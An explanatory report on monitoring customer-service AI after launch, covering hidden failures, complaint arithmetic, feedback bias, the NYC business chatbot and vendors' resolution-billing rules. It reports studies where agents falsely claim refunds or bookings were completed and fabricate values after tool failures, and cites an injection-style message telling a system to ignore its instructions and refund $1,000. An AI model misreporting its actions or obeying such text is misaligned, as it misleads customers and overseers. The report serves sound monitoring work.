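# Monitoring and maintaining customer-facing AI systems after launch

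## What a customer-facing AI system is and who looks after it

A customer-facing AI system is software that answers an organisation's customers in ordinary language and, increasingly, acts on their accounts. "Customer" here means anyone the system talks to, including patients and citizens. The system runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to what people write or say. Shops, banks, airlines, hospitals and city governments use such systems for work that call centres and front desks used to do alone. Earlier systems mostly answered questions, but newer ones also move money. On 30 November 2026, the cloud company Amazon Web Services announced additions to its customer service product, including agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

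The deployer is the organisation that offers the system to its customers. Before launch, it writes instructions, connects documents and tools, sets permissions and decides when a human employee takes over. These choices make up the configuration. Someone has to keep looking after the system once real customers are using it.

The running example in this report is an invented online retailer whose assistant handles 40,000 conversations a month. The assistant answers questions about orders and returns, and can refund up to $100 without an employee's approval.

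### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to the retailer that her $60 lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, tools and instructions as the core components, and adds filters and a way to hand the conversation to a person. Her message passes through them in roughly this order.

Filters, which builders call guardrails, first check whether the message is off topic, abusive or an attempt to manipulate the system. OpenAI's example of manipulation is a message telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. Its design uses several filters against such a message, since no single one is likely to be enough: small language models that classify it, a moderation service, and simple rules such as blocklists and length limits. The complaint about the lamp is harmless and goes through.

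The software then assembles the text that the model will work from, including the retailer's instructions (ask for the order number, check the delivery date, offer a replacement first), the conversation so far, and passages from the retailer's returns policy and help pages. A search program picks passages that resemble the customer's question. The model has no other dependable knowledge of what this retailer promises.

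The model uses that text to generate either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool. Tools are small programs that connect the model to the retailer's systems. One looks up the order and another starts the refund. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether staff can undo the action, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The $100 limit belongs in the refund tool's code, which would reject a $1,000 refund every time. If the limit were only in the written instructions, the refund could go through whenever the model failed to follow them.

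If the lamp had cost $240, the conversation would have gone to an employee. OpenAI names two usual triggers for such a handover: repeated failure, for instance when the system still doesn't understand what the customer wants after several attempts, and high-risk actions such as cancelling orders or authorising large refunds.

A wrong answer can begin at any of these points. The search may return an old version of the policy, the order tool may time out, or the model may misapply the right passage. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), an account of a customer service agent in live use, focuses on telling these failures apart. The agent's developers log each turn of a conversation so that they can trace a wrong answer to a missing rule, a poor search result or a bad final decision, rather than attributing every error to the language model.

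### What each party can see and change

Up to four parties have a hand in that refund. The exact division depends on contracts, but it usually looks like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trains the underlying model | Text sent to its model, as far as contracts allow; differences between model versions | The model, and the date on which a version stops working |
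| Platform vendor: sells deployers a ready-made service system | Conversations across its deployers; which model and search method produced an answer | The choice of model, the search software, built-in filters, the reports that deployers receive |
| Deployer: here, the retailer | The conversations and figures that the vendor's product displays; its own orders, payments and complaints | Instructions, documents, tools, permissions, handover rules, the choice of vendor |
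| Customer | Her own conversation, and whether the money arrived | How she words the request; whether she asks for a person, complains or gives up |

Some deployers build directly on a developer's model and also do the vendor's work. Either way, each party knows things the others don't. The retailer knows it shortened its returns period last week, and the vendor may know it replaced the search software on the same day. Only the customer knows that she bought a second lamp elsewhere because the answer put her off.

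*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), cites earlier work showing that developers, hosts and providers each hold only partial information about a system in use. Participants in NIST's workshops asked who should do the monitoring, and the report records this as an open question. In practice, monitoring a customer service system has to start with the deployer, since only the deployer knows what the right answer was supposed to be and can compare the conversation with the order and the payment.

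### Why configuration does not settle behaviour

A deployer could configure all this with care, test it, and still not know how the system will behave in its third month, partly because the same request does not always produce the same result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on a simulated airline service desk where the software issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. The study ran 26 tasks with verified answer keys five times each on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. Some variation remains even then, because rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers can change the output.

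Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model completes the task, and then average the scores over all tasks. A model that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1 on that task. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and this changed the success rate for many models. They say a system should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. The newest models broke the rules of the simulated desk much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model.

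This was a simulation with few tasks and one software set-up, and a language model judged the violations, so the scores don't carry over to a particular shop. But a shop's system can still give different decisions to two customers with the same cracked lamp, even if nothing in the system has changed, so a single successful test before launch is weak evidence about the next thousand conversations.

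Customers also ask questions that nobody planned for, for example when a courier goes on strike, a manufacturer recalls the lamp, or a discount code circulates with the wrong terms. Tests before launch contain only the questions that the retailer's staff thought of, in the words staff would use.

Outdated documents are harder to notice. If the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14 and updates the website but not the file that the assistant searches, the assistant will keep telling customers, in fluent English, that they have 30 days. Instructions can also develop problems over time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in live use, found through interviews that long instructions tend to build up as teams add exceptions, restrictions and policy rules. About 12% of the systems in its survey had instructions of more than 10,000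 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An employee who adds a rule to instructions that long may not notice that it contradicts another.

Finally, suppliers change the models. Fin, a customer service assistant that the software company Intercom launched in 2023, first ran on OpenAI's technology. In October 2024 Intercom moved it to Anthropic's model Claude, as The Letter Two's *‘It Delivers’* (2024) reported. In March 2026 Intercom switched Fin to a model it had trained itself. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) appeared the week after the company had "quietly shipped" the new model. By then Fin was handling over two million conversations a week, according to VentureBeat. In September, Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company, which by then was called Fin and had more than 30,000 client companies. A retailer that had used Fin from the start and never changed its own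 configuration could have had models from three developers behind its assistant in about three years.

Deployers who connect to a model directly can often choose a dated version, which keeps the model unchanged for a while but not permanently. OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated (still usable, with a shutdown date announced) or shut down, and warns that software relying on them may need occasional updates to keep working. On 2 June 2026 it announced that one image model would be shut down on 1 December. These notices can be unclear. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a team with a dated version of GPT-5 mini in live use asked whether the shutdown announced for 10 December 2026 covered only that version or the whole model family. Switching to a newer model is not always safe. Pan and colleagues describe teams that kept old models running beside new ones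 because an upgrade would have broken workflows built around the old model's behaviour.

### Monitoring and maintenance

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. They consider a system deployed once it is at least partly in operation, so a trial with a tenth of the retailer's customers counts. In customer service, monitoring means recording, measuring and reading what the system does with real customers to find out whether it still serves them as intended.

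Maintenance means acting on what monitoring finds and on changes from outside. Staff correct instructions and documents, repair tools, adjust the rules for handover, test a replacement model before the old one is withdrawn, and put things right for customers who received a wrong answer. Some of this resembles ordinary software upkeep, but a conventional refund form normally keeps working unless someone changes the code or a connected system fails. For the reasons above, the same can't be assumed of an AI assistant.

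Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the retailer.

| Category | What it covers | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system goes on working as intended | The share of refund decisions that match the written returns policy, this month against last |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers a steady service | Slow replies, outages, failed look-ups in the order database |
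| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its output is of high quality | Whether customers understand the answer and know that they are dealing with software |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to talk the assistant into an undeserved refund or another customer's address |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether answers about faulty goods match consumer law |
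| Large-scale impacts | Whether wide downstream effects are good for people | Whether customers who write in a second language get refunds less often over a year |

The categories overlap, as the authors acknowledge. Wrongly refusing to refund the cracked lamp is a failure of functionality and possibly of compliance. The categories are mainly useful for checking that monitoring doesn't focus on some areas and neglect others. A retailer whose only live display shows response times and outages is doing only operational monitoring, and the display would show no problem even if the system mishandled refunds for a month.

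The scheme is based on workshops and a literature review rather than tests on live systems. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One drew 33 federal specialists, another 26 outside experts, and the largest 157 participants, about half of whom described themselves as academic researchers. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, working from notes because nobody had recorded the sessions. The scheme is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how common each difficulty is.

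Rao and colleagues' main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants often could not say what to measure. They lacked agreed thresholds for stepping in and reference answers to check outputs against. They also named cost and competitive pressure as obstacles.

### How teams check their systems in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* shows what teams do when there are no settled methods. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in pilot use, and ran an online survey of people who build agents. They received 306 valid survey responses and kept the 86 about systems in production or on trial. All questions were optional, so the number of answers behind each figure varies.

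Of the 67 respondents who identified their system's main users, 40% named external customers and 52% named their organisation's own employees. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their system, 74% had people check its outputs, 52% used a language model as a grader and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, a curated collection of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and observation of the live system. The other five had built their own benchmark sets, one from scratch with expert-labelled answers and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

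The 74% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers internal systems as well as customer-facing ones and counts end users as "people" along with experts and operators. Pan and colleagues also found that even the outward-facing systems typically supported a human specialist, who made the final check on the output. The retailer's assistant has no such specialist checking refunds under $100. Rabanser and colleagues class customer service chatbots among systems whose output is the final action, so an unreliable answer turns directly into a failure.

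The sample is clearly skewed toward leading teams, which Pan and colleagues set out to study. The interviews began with large technology companies in the researchers' professional network and spread from there, and most of the teams were in the Americas. Company policy decided who could take part. The survey went out through events and an online course linked to the University of California, Berkeley, a practitioners' meetup, and social media. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work and warn against reading them as fixed rates for a field that was changing quickly in 2025. A shop that bought a ready-made assistant and wrote two pages of instructions would hardly appear in such a sample, and its checks seem unlikely to be more thorough than those of the teams that do.

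The invented retailer is a shop of that kind. Suppose its assistant gives a materially wrong answer in 2% of its 40,000 monthly conversations, or 800 a month. An answer is materially wrong if a customer who relied on it would lose money, time or something she was entitled to. The 2% was chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real product. Nobody at the retailer knows the error rate, because the monthly report lists all 40,000 conversations without identifying the ones with wrong answers.

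## Why complaints and technical alarms miss most failures

The retailer can learn about its 800 wrong answers a month from software alarms or customer complaints. The alarms usually track uptime (the share of time the service is available), latency (how long a reply takes) and the error rate (the share of requests that end in an error code). These figures measure whether and how quickly replies arrive, so they can't distinguish a false reply that arrives within two seconds from a true one.

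A hidden failure is one that triggers no technical alarm and no complaint. The table groups these failures by how they go unnoticed.

### How failures escape notice

| Hidden failure | Example at the retailer | Why the alarms stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A fluent wrong answer | The assistant gives a customer 30 days to return a lamp when the policy now allows 14 | The reply is complete and on time, and no program has failed |
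| A false report that an action is done | The assistant confirms a refund that it never started | A tool that the assistant never called cannot return an error |
| A customer who gives up | She closes the chat after three replies that miss her question | A closed chat looks the same whether she is satisfied or fed up |
| A right that the assistant never mentions | It offers a voucher for the cracked lamp and leaves out the refund due to her | Everything in the reply may be true |
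| Worse service for one group or language | Customers who write in Spanish get refunds less often for the same faults | Replies in Spanish arrive as fast as the others |
| A slow decline | Wrong answers rise from 2% to 4% of conversations over six months | Nothing breaks on any particular day, and none of the three figures counts wrong answers |

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that users don't point out. They used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had received free access in exchange for publication. The model marked 62,557 conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Three patterns were each more common than all the visible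 failures combined: users leaving abruptly, ChatGPT answering a different question from the one the user meant, and users accepting confident wrong answers.

The 79% doesn't transfer directly to a service desk. It comes from general chats, on topics from fiction to computer code, and in 63% of them the user wrote only one message and so had no later chance to object. In conversations with several turns, the invisible share of failures was 50%. A second model agreed with the first on 94% of the failure labels in a sample of 10,000, but nobody asked the users. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which is to be expected when the user never replies to the answer. A better model would probably reduce the retailer's 800 wrong answers without making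 the remaining ones easier to notice.

False reports of completed actions are common in simulated customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 test runs in which models from eight families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. When only the agent controlled the records, it claimed a success that the records contradicted in 44–52% of failures. The share was 3% when a simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The retailer's refunds resemble the first case, because a customer can't look into the payment system. Refunds also normally take some days, so she has no reason to worry when nothing arrives at first.

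One reason technical alarms miss failures is that they generally count error markers, and a failed tool may instead return an empty response that looks normal. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response carried an error marker, and agents that received one reported the failure honestly. An assistant is therefore most likely to make up a delivery date when the order database returns an unmarked blank, which the alarm doesn't count. Adding one sentence to the instructions that named a failure state for the agent to report cut fabrication roughly tenfold.

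Even a tool call that finishes without an error may not do what the user wanted. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, distinguishes between these two kinds of success. In one inbox-sorting task, the agent passed all six automatic checks but ran out of steps before finishing the job. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told its user a flight booking was complete and entered both flights in the calendar as "confirmed" without ever verifying the booking.

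Customers were silently giving up on customer service long before companies used language models to provide it. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), which uses data from a telecom company's message-based service desk, lists silent departure from the queue as a feature of text-based contact centres. A deployer may even count such a departure as an assumed resolution, a conversation it treats as solved because the customer left without asking for more help.

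The failures in the last three rows of the table are even harder to detect, because a single conversation may contain no visible fault. Someone has to compare the voucher offer with what the law or the returns policy entitled the customer to. Unequal service appears only when someone compares groups of customers, so the deployer must know who belongs to each group. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops named this as a gap and wanted to know who was using a system without capturing identifying information. A slow decline is one result of drift, a change over time in what customers ask or how the system answers. To detect the decline, the retailer needs a baseline measurement and the reference answers that the workshop participants said they lacked.

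### From 800 failures to 24 complaints

A failure becomes a complaint only if the customer notices it and then reports it:

complaints = failures × chance the customer notices × chance she reports what she noticed

Suppose that 30% of the retailer's affected customers notice the wrong answer and 10% of those report it. Both percentages are invented, like the 800. The retailer would then receive 24 complaints a month (800 × 0.30 × 0.10). The other 776 failures would bring no complaint, and in 560 of them the customer wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong.

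The 24 complaints arrive among about 200 on other matters, such as late parcels. If failures double to 1,600, the monthly total rises from 224 to 248. Chance alone typically moves a count that averages 224 by about 15 in either direction (roughly the square root of the average). A manager who investigates only when the total is at least two such swings above average, or 254 or more, would have little more than a one-in-three chance of catching the doubling in any given month. Holidays and courier strikes make real complaint numbers vary more than this. A fourfold rise in failures would take the total to 296 and would probably stand out.

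The 24 are also not labeled as AI failures. If the warehouse refuses a customer's return on day 20, she will probably complain about the warehouse, and an employee will file her complaint under returns.

Evidence from the UK suggests that 10% is too low for problems that people do notice. For the *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024*, Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of consumers about problems with purchases over the previous 12 months and collected details of almost 10,000 problems. Consumers took action on 78% of them, and in 75% of those cases they contacted the seller directly, so sellers heard about just under 60% of all the problems this way. Replacing the 10% with this figure gives about 140 complaints a month. A doubling would then add another 140, which would be hard to overlook.

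For the retailer's assistant, the true figure is probably well below 60%. The survey counted problems that people still remembered and that had caused them stress or lost them time or money, and many wrong answers in a chat are less serious. People who did nothing most often said the problem wasn't serious enough, and the median value of the product in those cases was £30. Customers who do contact the retailer usually write to the same assistant, so their protest may never be counted as a complaint among the month's 40,000 conversations. *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025) reports that public complaints can fail too, with 43% of US customers' complaints on social media producing no result, up from 32% in 2022.

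Surveys of this kind can't measure the share of customers who notice a failure, because people can't report what they never noticed. For a fluent wrong answer, that share may be far below 30%. In that case, the retailer would get little warning even if customers who noticed readily complained.

### Who gives feedback and who stays silent

Many deployers ask customers to rate the conversation, but few customers do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of about 6,300 conversations.

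Customers who leave a rating may differ from those who don't. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, analysed 8,880 contacts that a consumer-goods company handled by chat assistant and phone over 30 days. Customers rated 537 of them, or 6%. The researchers had a language model estimate satisfaction on a five-point scale from every transcript. The estimates averaged 3.62 for rated contacts and 2.91 for unrated ones, so the ratings made the service look better than it was.

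The size of that gap is uncertain. Dimension Labs, which published the study, makes the platform that produced the estimates. Hong and Potteiger could check the estimates only against customers who had left a rating, who were mostly satisfied. Most ratings came from chat, while the silent group included phone calls with staff, so the difference in channel may explain part of the gap. A participant in the NIST workshops described the opposite bias, saying that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. The direction of the bias can differ between services, and a deployer can't correct for it without knowing which way its own ratings lean.

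A high rating doesn't prove that the customer got what she needed, either. Hong and Potteiger read the transcripts in which the estimate and the rating were far apart. One customer, missing a bag from a delivery, gave five out of five to a chat in which the assistant noted the details but couldn't solve the problem. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) used an AI interviewer to question people who had just used a chatbot. Asked for a rating, many gave a perfect five, but scores derived from their interview answers included many more ones and twos. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected conversations along with users' notes on how things turned out. Of the 194 conversations, 45 had failed, yet users gave those an average rating of 3.02, against 4.54 for the others. Most of the failures were clear only to a reader who had the user's note as well as the transcript, and a retailer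 rarely has such a note.

Customers also react in their next messages, and a deployer can search for those reactions without surveying them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 110 chatbot conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. This fits with the lower invisible share that Potts and Sudhof found in conversations with several turns. But when Liu and colleagues used a language model to detect feedback, it caught only 36% of it.

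Dissatisfaction is harder to detect when the user doesn't state it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied 107 conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. About 18% of user messages followed such an answer, and one of the dissatisfied users had typed only "SHORTER". The best detection methods scored around 33% on a measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 18% for random guessing. The sample is too small for the exact scores to mean much, but they don't support the idea that software can reliably detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message. Nam and colleagues had more success with openly emotional wording. Their software found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. They caution that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly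 wrong.

Positive feedback can also be a sign of failure. In one of their two datasets, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts behind positive feedback were attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and users were praising it for complying. Similarly, a customer who talks the retailer's assistant into an undeserved refund is likely to thank it.

Some customers are also less likely to complain than others. Addario and colleagues found that consumers aged 18 to 39 and those in financial difficulty were more likely than others to have problems, to do nothing about them and to suffer the worst consequences. People whose health conditions affected their daily lives were also more likely to leave a problem alone. A retailer that sets its priorities by counting complaints will therefore tend to overlook the customers for whom $60 matters most.

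### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City Mayor Eric Adams's administration announced a chatbot for business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust". He added that a case like Air Canada's, whose chatbot had given a wrong answer about refunds, "can't happen to government".

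On 29 March 2024, the investigative newsroom The Markup published its tests of the chatbot. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* called the chatbot's information "dangerously inaccurate" in the worst cases. The reporters had asked questions that a business owner might ask. The chatbot answered that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

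The city kept the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Adams as saying "we took the whole story and we gave it over to the team", so the city used the reporters' article as its list of faults. New text on the page described the chatbot as "a beta product" and told visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be a source of professional business advice, it answered yes. The reporters also twice entered a reader's question about withholding rent, word for word, and both answers differed sharply from the one the reader had received.

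TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quotes a spokesperson for the city's technology office, who pointed out that the site encouraged users to double-check answers against the links provided. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called the decision to leave the chatbot up "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The disclaimer warned users but left the checking to business owners who had come because they didn't know the rules.

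The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Early in 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a place to save money as he faced a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsroom's reporting and brought it to him. By 4 February 2026, more than 22 months after the first article, the city had taken the chatbot down.

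Complaints were unlikely to expose these wrong answers. An owner who asks whether she may keep part of the tips doesn't know the rule, and if the chatbot says yes, she has little reason to check. The loss then falls on a waiter or a tenant, who can't complain about a conversation he never saw. Technical alarms could have missed the errors too, because a chatbot can give wrong answers while its uptime and latency are perfect.

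To find the errors before reporters did, the city needed a list of questions to which its agencies already knew the legal answers, starting with wages, tips, cash and housing vouchers, and an official from the responsible agency to judge the replies. Because the answers varied, staff would have had to ask each question several times and in different words, and again after every change to the system. They would also have had to read a random sample of real conversations, since owners ask things that officials don't think of. Someone would have needed the authority to switch off a topic when the answers were wrong. None of this is technically difficult, and the reporters found the errors using the public web page. If the city ran its own tests before March 2024, they either missed these errors or didn't lead to a correction.

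### Which serious failures surface anyway

A deployer could argue that most hidden failures are small and that serious ones come to light anyway. The UK survey partly supports this. The median value of the product was £100 when consumers took action and £60 when they did not. They acted on 91% of problems with furniture and appliances but 41% of those with stationery, books, magazines and newspapers. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most closely associated with software development, where many users are experts who can check the result.

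Customers tend to complain when they themselves suffer a clear loss, soon enough to connect it with the conversation. If a retailer's assistant confirms a $60 refund and the money never arrives, many customers will write again. Many will also complain about a double charge or an assistant that stops answering.

Even large losses can go unreported, though. In the UK survey, the median product value was £189 where people did nothing because they expected a complaint to fail, compared with £100 for problems they acted on. Failures that do become public may also emerge late. New York's chatbot had been public for about five months when the first article appeared. At the retailer, five months would mean 4,000 wrong answers, and reporters are much less likely to test a lamp shop's system than a city government's. Participants in the NIST workshops said that the tracking of AI incidents in general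 depends heavily on news coverage.

Complaints are least likely to reveal a failure when each customer loses little or when nobody affected can recognise the harm. If 800 customers a month each lose $15, the total is $12,000 a month, but hardly anyone will complain about $15. A customer who is never told she has a right to a refund doesn't know anything went wrong. The same is true of a customer who writes in Spanish and is refused a refund, because she can't see that the assistant gave one to someone who wrote in English about the same cracked lamp.

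## Choosing what to measure and whose interest it serves

Because complaints and alarms reveal so little, the retailer has to decide which figures to collect. The vendor's dashboard will supply several automatically, most of which measure how much work the assistant saves the retailer's staff. Figures that better reflect customers' interests take more effort to collect, because employees have to compare conversations with orders, payments and later contacts.

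### What the common measures count

| Measure | What it counts | How it can improve while customers do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of conversations that end without reaching an employee | The assistant makes it harder to ask for a person, and more customers give up |
| Resolution rate | Share of conversations that the vendor's rule counts as solved | More customers leave without replying, and the rule treats silence as success |
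| Satisfaction score | Average rating among customers who leave one | Unhappy customers close the chat before the rating request appears |
| Handling time | Time from the first message to the end of the conversation | Answers get shorter and less complete, and customers leave sooner |
| Cost per contact | Cost of the service divided by the number of contacts | One problem takes several cheap contacts instead of one dearer one |
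| Correct outcome | Share of checked conversations in which the customer got what policy and law entitled her to | The retailer makes its returns policy meaner, so more refusals become correct |
| Repeat contact within seven days | Share of customers who come back about the same problem, on any channel | Customers stop trying |
| Time to reach a person | Time from asking for a person to the first reply from one | Customers who give up in the queue drop out of the average |
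| Refunds owed and paid | Money paid on time as a share of money owed | The retailer counts only approved refunds as owed, so wrongly refused ones vanish |
| Results by group | Any of these figures, split by language, channel or type of customer | The gap closes because the better-served group now gets worse service |

*Resolution rate optimization*, a help page from the platform vendor Ada, acknowledges that containment doesn't distinguish satisfied customers from those who gave up. Cost per contact can be just as misleading. Suppose an employee used to settle a complaint about a damaged lamp in one contact costing $6. Now the customer tries the assistant three times, at $1 each, before reaching the same employee. Cost per contact falls from $6 to $2.25, but the cost of settling the complaint rises to $9, and the customer has to explain the problem four times.

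Correct outcome and the measures below it are harder to inflate, because each depends on what happened to the customer and not only on how the chat ended. Many deployers will still start with the vendor's resolution rate because they already have it.

### How Fin counts a resolution

Under its published billing rules, Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its assistant Fin in chat and email, at most once per conversation. The main outcome in customer service is a resolution, which the customer can confirm, for instance by typing "Ok thanks". Intercom also charges for an assumed resolution, when the customer stops replying after Fin has given an answer. For deployers who use Fin with another company's service software, Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence.

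Suppose Fin ran the retailer's assistant and offered the customer with the cracked lamp a voucher instead of a refund. If she closes the window in annoyance, the retailer pays $0.99. Intercom's help page confirms the charge in this case. If Fin detects her frustration and passes her to an employee, the retailer pays nothing. If she returns to the same conversation a week later for more help, Intercom deducts the charge from the retailer's bill, even in a new billing period. The published rule includes no such deduction if she phones or emails instead. If she stops replying after Fin asks a clarifying question, the retailer pays nothing, since Fin hasn't yet given an answer.

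Some conversations that an employee has to finish also cost $0.99. If the retailer configures Fin to collect photographs of the damage and then pass the case to staff, Intercom charges for that handover. The rules are less clear about a customer who asks for a person. Intercom promises no charge if she does so "at any point", but says further down the page that a conversation still counts as resolved if Fin is set to collect information before the handover and she stops replying. Phone outcomes cost $1.99 each, and a call counts as one if the line disconnects "for any reason" after the caller has had one answer, unless the caller has asked for a person.

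Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the fee more loosely, as due only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue.

Deployers who check the count get very different results. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on Intercom's user forum, covers 40 tickets from four weeks. Fin had marked 16 (40%) as resolved, but the deployer judged that it hadn't solved nine of them. That leaves seven of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). More than a year later, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked other deployers about false resolutions. One deployer with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited its conversations and typically found only a handful, mostly cases where Fin's answer was good but the customer hadn't followed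 it or hadn't liked it. These are two forum posts about different businesses, so the retailer can't work out its own rate from either.

### How other vendors draw the line

The table compares Fin's rule with those of Zendesk, HubSpot (from *Understand the customer agent*), Ada and Gorgias. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the rule for Salesforce's Help Agent, which Martin got from Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at Salesforce.

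| Product | Silence before a conversation can count | What stops a silent conversation from counting |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | 24 hours after the last answer | A request for more help, including a later one in the same conversation |
| Zendesk | 72 hours | For billing, a language model that reads the text and finds the request unresolved |
| HubSpot | 72 hours after the customer's last message | A request for a person, or words that trigger a handover rule; later complaints don't count |
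| Salesforce Help Agent | 2 hours in messaging, 10 minutes by voice | Fewer than two turns, a request for a person, or explicitly negative final feedback |
| Ada | 24 hours in web chat, 72 hours in email | A language model that finds the answer irrelevant, inaccurate or unsafe |
| Gorgias | 72 hours | The customer needing an employee within that time |

Suppose the lamp customer exchanges a few messages with the assistant, closes the tab and buys a lamp elsewhere. Salesforce would bill the retailer after two hours. When Martin asked about this case, Raje answered that "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* reported that an unsatisfied customer who leaves costs the retailer nothing, but under Raje's rule this is true only if she says she is unsatisfied or leaves almost at once. Fin would count her conversation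 as resolved after a day, and HubSpot would do so after three days if the assistant had shared a help article or performed an action.

At Zendesk and Ada, the result depends on whether a language model detects from the text that something went wrong. This check should catch many replies that missed the question. It is less likely to catch a refund that the assistant confirmed but never started, because that conversation reads like a success.

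Vendors also change their definitions. Zendesk bills only for "verified resolutions", the conversations that pass its model's check. It doesn't charge for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". Its headline rate included only verified resolutions until 18 May 2026, when it added contained ones. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warned deployers that their rate might rise as a result. If 500 of 1,000 conversations pass the check and 150 fail it, the rate goes from 50% to 65% without any customer getting better service. Yet Zendesk's *Automated resolution rate*, a guide to the same measure, advises deployers to exclude "contained" interactions where the user gives up. Zendesk (2025) had already announced that, by the end of February 2026, it would remove the resolution categories that deployers defined themselves in its advanced product.

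Zendesk recalculated up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard trend stays consistent but no longer matches reports a deployer saved earlier. Ada left past conversations as they were when it began introducing a new assessment on 10 November 2026, so a deployer's rate may jump or drop on the day of the switch.

How a vendor counts customers who go silent can affect its resolution rate more than any real difference between products. *The AI resolution rate gap*, by Jovanović, re-counted 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, a smaller competitor of these vendors. Outlearn's assistant closed 45.9% of them without a person and handed over 5.7%. In the remaining 48.4%, the visitor left or stopped replying after an answer. Counting every silent visitor as satisfied would raise the rate to 94.3%, which Jovanović presents as a ceiling. Even the 45.9% may include unsolved problems,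 since an assistant can close a conversation after a wrong answer.

### From 65% reported to 54% solved

A deployer can correct for silence by finding out what happened to some of the silent customers. Suppose the retailer's dashboard shows 26,000 of the month's 40,000 conversations as resolved, or 65%. Customers confirmed 8,000 of these, and the other 18,000 are assumed resolutions. Employees follow up on a random sample of 400 of the 18,000 and find 100 problems unsolved.

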